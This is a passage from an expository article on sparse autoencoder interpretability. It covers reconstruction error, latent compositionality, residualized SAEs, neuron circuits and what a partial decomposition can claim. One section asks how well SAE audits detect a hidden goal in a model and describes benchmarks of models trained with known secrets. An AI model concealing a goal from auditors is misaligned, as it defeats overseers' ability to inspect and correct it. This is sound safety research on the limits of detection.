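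Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local model predicts such changes by making them in both the local model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared difference was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The frozen normalisation probably contributed to them, along with the fixed error. Exact agreement on the unchanged prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do if one of the latents changed.

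Holding the SAE's error fixed is still useful for studying how latents work together. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 strongest latents on each prompt and removed them in 384 random combinations, leaving the rest of the activation, including the SAE's error, unchanged. They then tested whether the summed effects of individual latents predicted the effect of each combination.

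In most settings, the predicted effects closely matched the actual ones. The rank correlation between them averaged 0.978 across 18 combinations of models and tasks, and rose to 0.996 when the prediction also included interactions between pairs of latents. The effects of adding 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B were much less predictable, with a correlation of 0.59 using individual effects alone and 0.78 when pairwise interactions were included.

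Ma, Mei and Sala also found that reconstruction quality is almost unrelated to this property. They compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks and pooled the results for individual prompts across the SAEs, which gave 1,800 data points per task. They measured how often the sum of individual effects got the direction of a combined effect wrong. This rate had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with FVU, so a larger reconstruction error did not go with worse predictions. The rate had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with the share of behaviour that individual effects left unexplained, although some of this correlation is expected because both measures come from the same fitted predictions.

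A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) therefore does not guarantee that researchers can combine latents into a reliable joint explanation. The experiment cannot show whether the discarded activity is harmless, because the error stayed in place throughout. It also tested only the strongest latents, and weak ones may combine differently.

### Replacing several layers at once

Errors interact when researchers substitute reconstructions at several layers without restoring what is missing. Let e₁ be the error at the first replaced layer, and let J be the matrix that describes how the layers in between pass on a small change. The second SAE then receives approximately x₂ − Je₁ instead of the original activation x₂, and makes an error e₂′ of its own. Its output differs from x₂ by

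Je₁ + e₂′.

If the two terms are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 0.1, their sum has a squared length of 0.2. This total can be larger if they point the same way. But if the second SAE would have dropped exactly the content that is already missing, it removes nothing more, and the total stays at 0.1.

*RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors from different layers combine by replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B separately and together. With ordinary SAEs, adding the four separate increases in loss overstated the joint increase, especially when few latents were active. This may be partly because a feature lost at one layer cannot be lost again at the next.

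They then tested residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs. A linear map predicts a later layer's activation from that of the previous selected layer, and that later layer's SAE learns only what the map fails to predict. The final reconstruction adds the SAE's output to the prediction. Engels and colleagues had likewise used SAEs trained on earlier components to reduce the error.

The ReSAEs had a larger reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs, leaving 14% to 22% of the variance unexplained across budgets of 40 to 320 latents, compared with 10% to 18%. Yet when every SAE received activations from the unmodified model, the ReSAEs increased the loss less at every budget. With 320 latents, they gave a loss of 2.398 nats, 0.138 above the original model's. When later SAEs received activations already changed by earlier replacements, the ReSAEs were better at 160 and 320 latents, but ordinary SAEs were better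 at very small budgets.

A smaller error is thus not always less harmful. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs preserve the components most relevant to later computation. How the two designs use their budgets may also matter. In an ordinary SAE, a weak feature that persists through the model must be among the active latents at each replaced layer to be kept. In a ReSAE, the linear map can carry the feature forward once an earlier SAE has captured it. The reconstruction at the fourth layer can therefore use latents from all four SAEs, so the comparison at equal budgets is not quite equal there.

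Even measures closer to the model's behaviour can disagree. The researchers behind the 2025 review trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. The predictions improved, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, while FVU hardly changed. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the share of the computation running through latents did not rise. Across designs, though, lower reconstruction error usually went with a higher replacement score, so reconstruction error is still useful for a first comparison.

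### Three claims of completeness

The claim that an SAE explains a model can mean that the SAE has found every feature, that its reconstruction is good enough to preserve some behaviours, or that the named latents explain a particular output, and each of these needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has a latent | Searches of the error find nothing the model uses, and the same searches succeed on features hidden there on purpose | One feature that the model uses and that has no latent |
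| The reconstruction suffices for a behaviour | The behaviour and the KL divergence barely change without the error, on varied examples | Damage that disappears when the error returns |
| The named latents explain this output | Few error nodes on the main paths, and changes to the latents have the predicted effects in the original model | A large effect from the error, or failed predictions |

An SAE could have a latent for every feature and still produce an inadequate reconstruction, because its sparsity rule drops weak features that the model may need. Weak activity is therefore most directly relevant to whether the reconstruction is sufficient, and finding more features would not settle that question.

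The latents could also reconstruct the model's activity well enough without explaining how the model works. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a model that solves a task in two steps and a cross-layer transcoder that reproduces its outputs with zero error in one step. The explanation therefore omits the middle step. The post argues that the sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, because a single latent that writes to several layers is penalized less than one latent for each step.

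Conversely, a few latents may explain one output well even if the dictionary lacks thousands of features that this output does not depend on. This is the easiest of the three claims to achieve, but a good graph score does not establish it. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can miss part of the explanation even when every error node is small. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct.

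The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A replacement model that exactly matches the original on one prompt can support a limited claim without establishing stronger ones, because the match includes computation assigned to error nodes.

### Why the error weakens a claim of absence

If a latent is active and changing it alters the output as predicted, that is evidence that the model uses something along the latent's direction, even though the autoencoder leaves some error. But if no latent for a property is active, the property may be absent or it may be in the error term.

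How much such silence should count depends on how often the SAE would reveal the property if it were there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. If an SAE would reveal the goal 70% of the time and never gives false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%.

If the goal is weakly represented and the SAE would reveal it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%. An FVU of 0.1 does not imply a detection rate of 90%, because the error may contain all of one property and none of another.

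Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models with known secrets and checking how often their methods find those secrets. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a benchmark of this kind, with secrets that range from a single hidden word to a complex goal. To support a claim about weak activity, the benchmark would need secrets that the model represents weakly. Otherwise, a method that finds only strong signals would look more reliable than it is.

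An inactive latent can also be part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. Explaining why a model invents facts about an unfamiliar person may require knowing why these latents were inactive. Standard attribution graphs show only active latents, so they leave these out. Comparing prompts about known and unknown people helped the researchers find them, and the same method could reveal a latent just below its threshold on one of two prompts.

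### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by building circuits from the model's own neurons. The neurons in an MLP block together determine its output exactly, so the circuit needs no error node.

Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons, far more than the number of latents, to explain half of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that this comparison used the outputs of the MLP blocks. When they instead used the neuron values inside the blocks, just before the final matrix multiplication, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B.

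MLP neurons are harder to interpret, however, because one neuron can respond in unrelated contexts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a full set of MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the nodes. Transcoders reached a given score with fewer active units. When researchers keep only the strongest neurons to make the graph readable, they again discard weak activity. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than MLPs reduced to their strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

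Neuron circuits also vary from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of a typical circuit. When the circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead, the components that appeared in at least half of them made up 78% to 89% of a typical circuit, depending on the attribution method. But those components were not specific to a task, since removing one task's circuit often hurt another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit.

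Removing the neurons shared between a task's examples hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did, so the shared neurons did matter. Li and Subramani also found preliminary evidence that circuits built from latents are still either inconsistent or unspecific. Even if an explanation of one output has no reconstruction error, we may therefore learn little from it about how the model handles the task in general.

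### Partial explanations and the laboratories' position

Researchers who use SAEs can reply that every science works with approximations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare interpretability to biology, where researchers use different models at different levels and do not wait for a complete description of an organism. The comparison supports using SAEs, but researchers still need to know where the approximation fails. The average reconstruction error on ordinary text does not show how large the error could be for a rare behaviour.

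Partial decompositions have already proved useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed the latents in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as female professors, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after further training. The method needed only enough of the latents that carried the unwanted signal, not a latent for every feature, and the researchers could check the result on balanced data.

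Arora and colleagues steered a model's reasoning about cities, states and capitals with small groups of neurons, so useful interventions do not require SAEs either. In both cases, the researchers tested a positive claim about parts they had identified, which is much easier than showing that the rest contains nothing important.

The laboratories do not claim to have a complete decomposition. Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits "only a partial description" of the model's computation, partly because of error nodes. The 2025 review reports that error nodes are often "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits. It still argues that existing tools can answer many important questions, and that the field should put more effort into using them.
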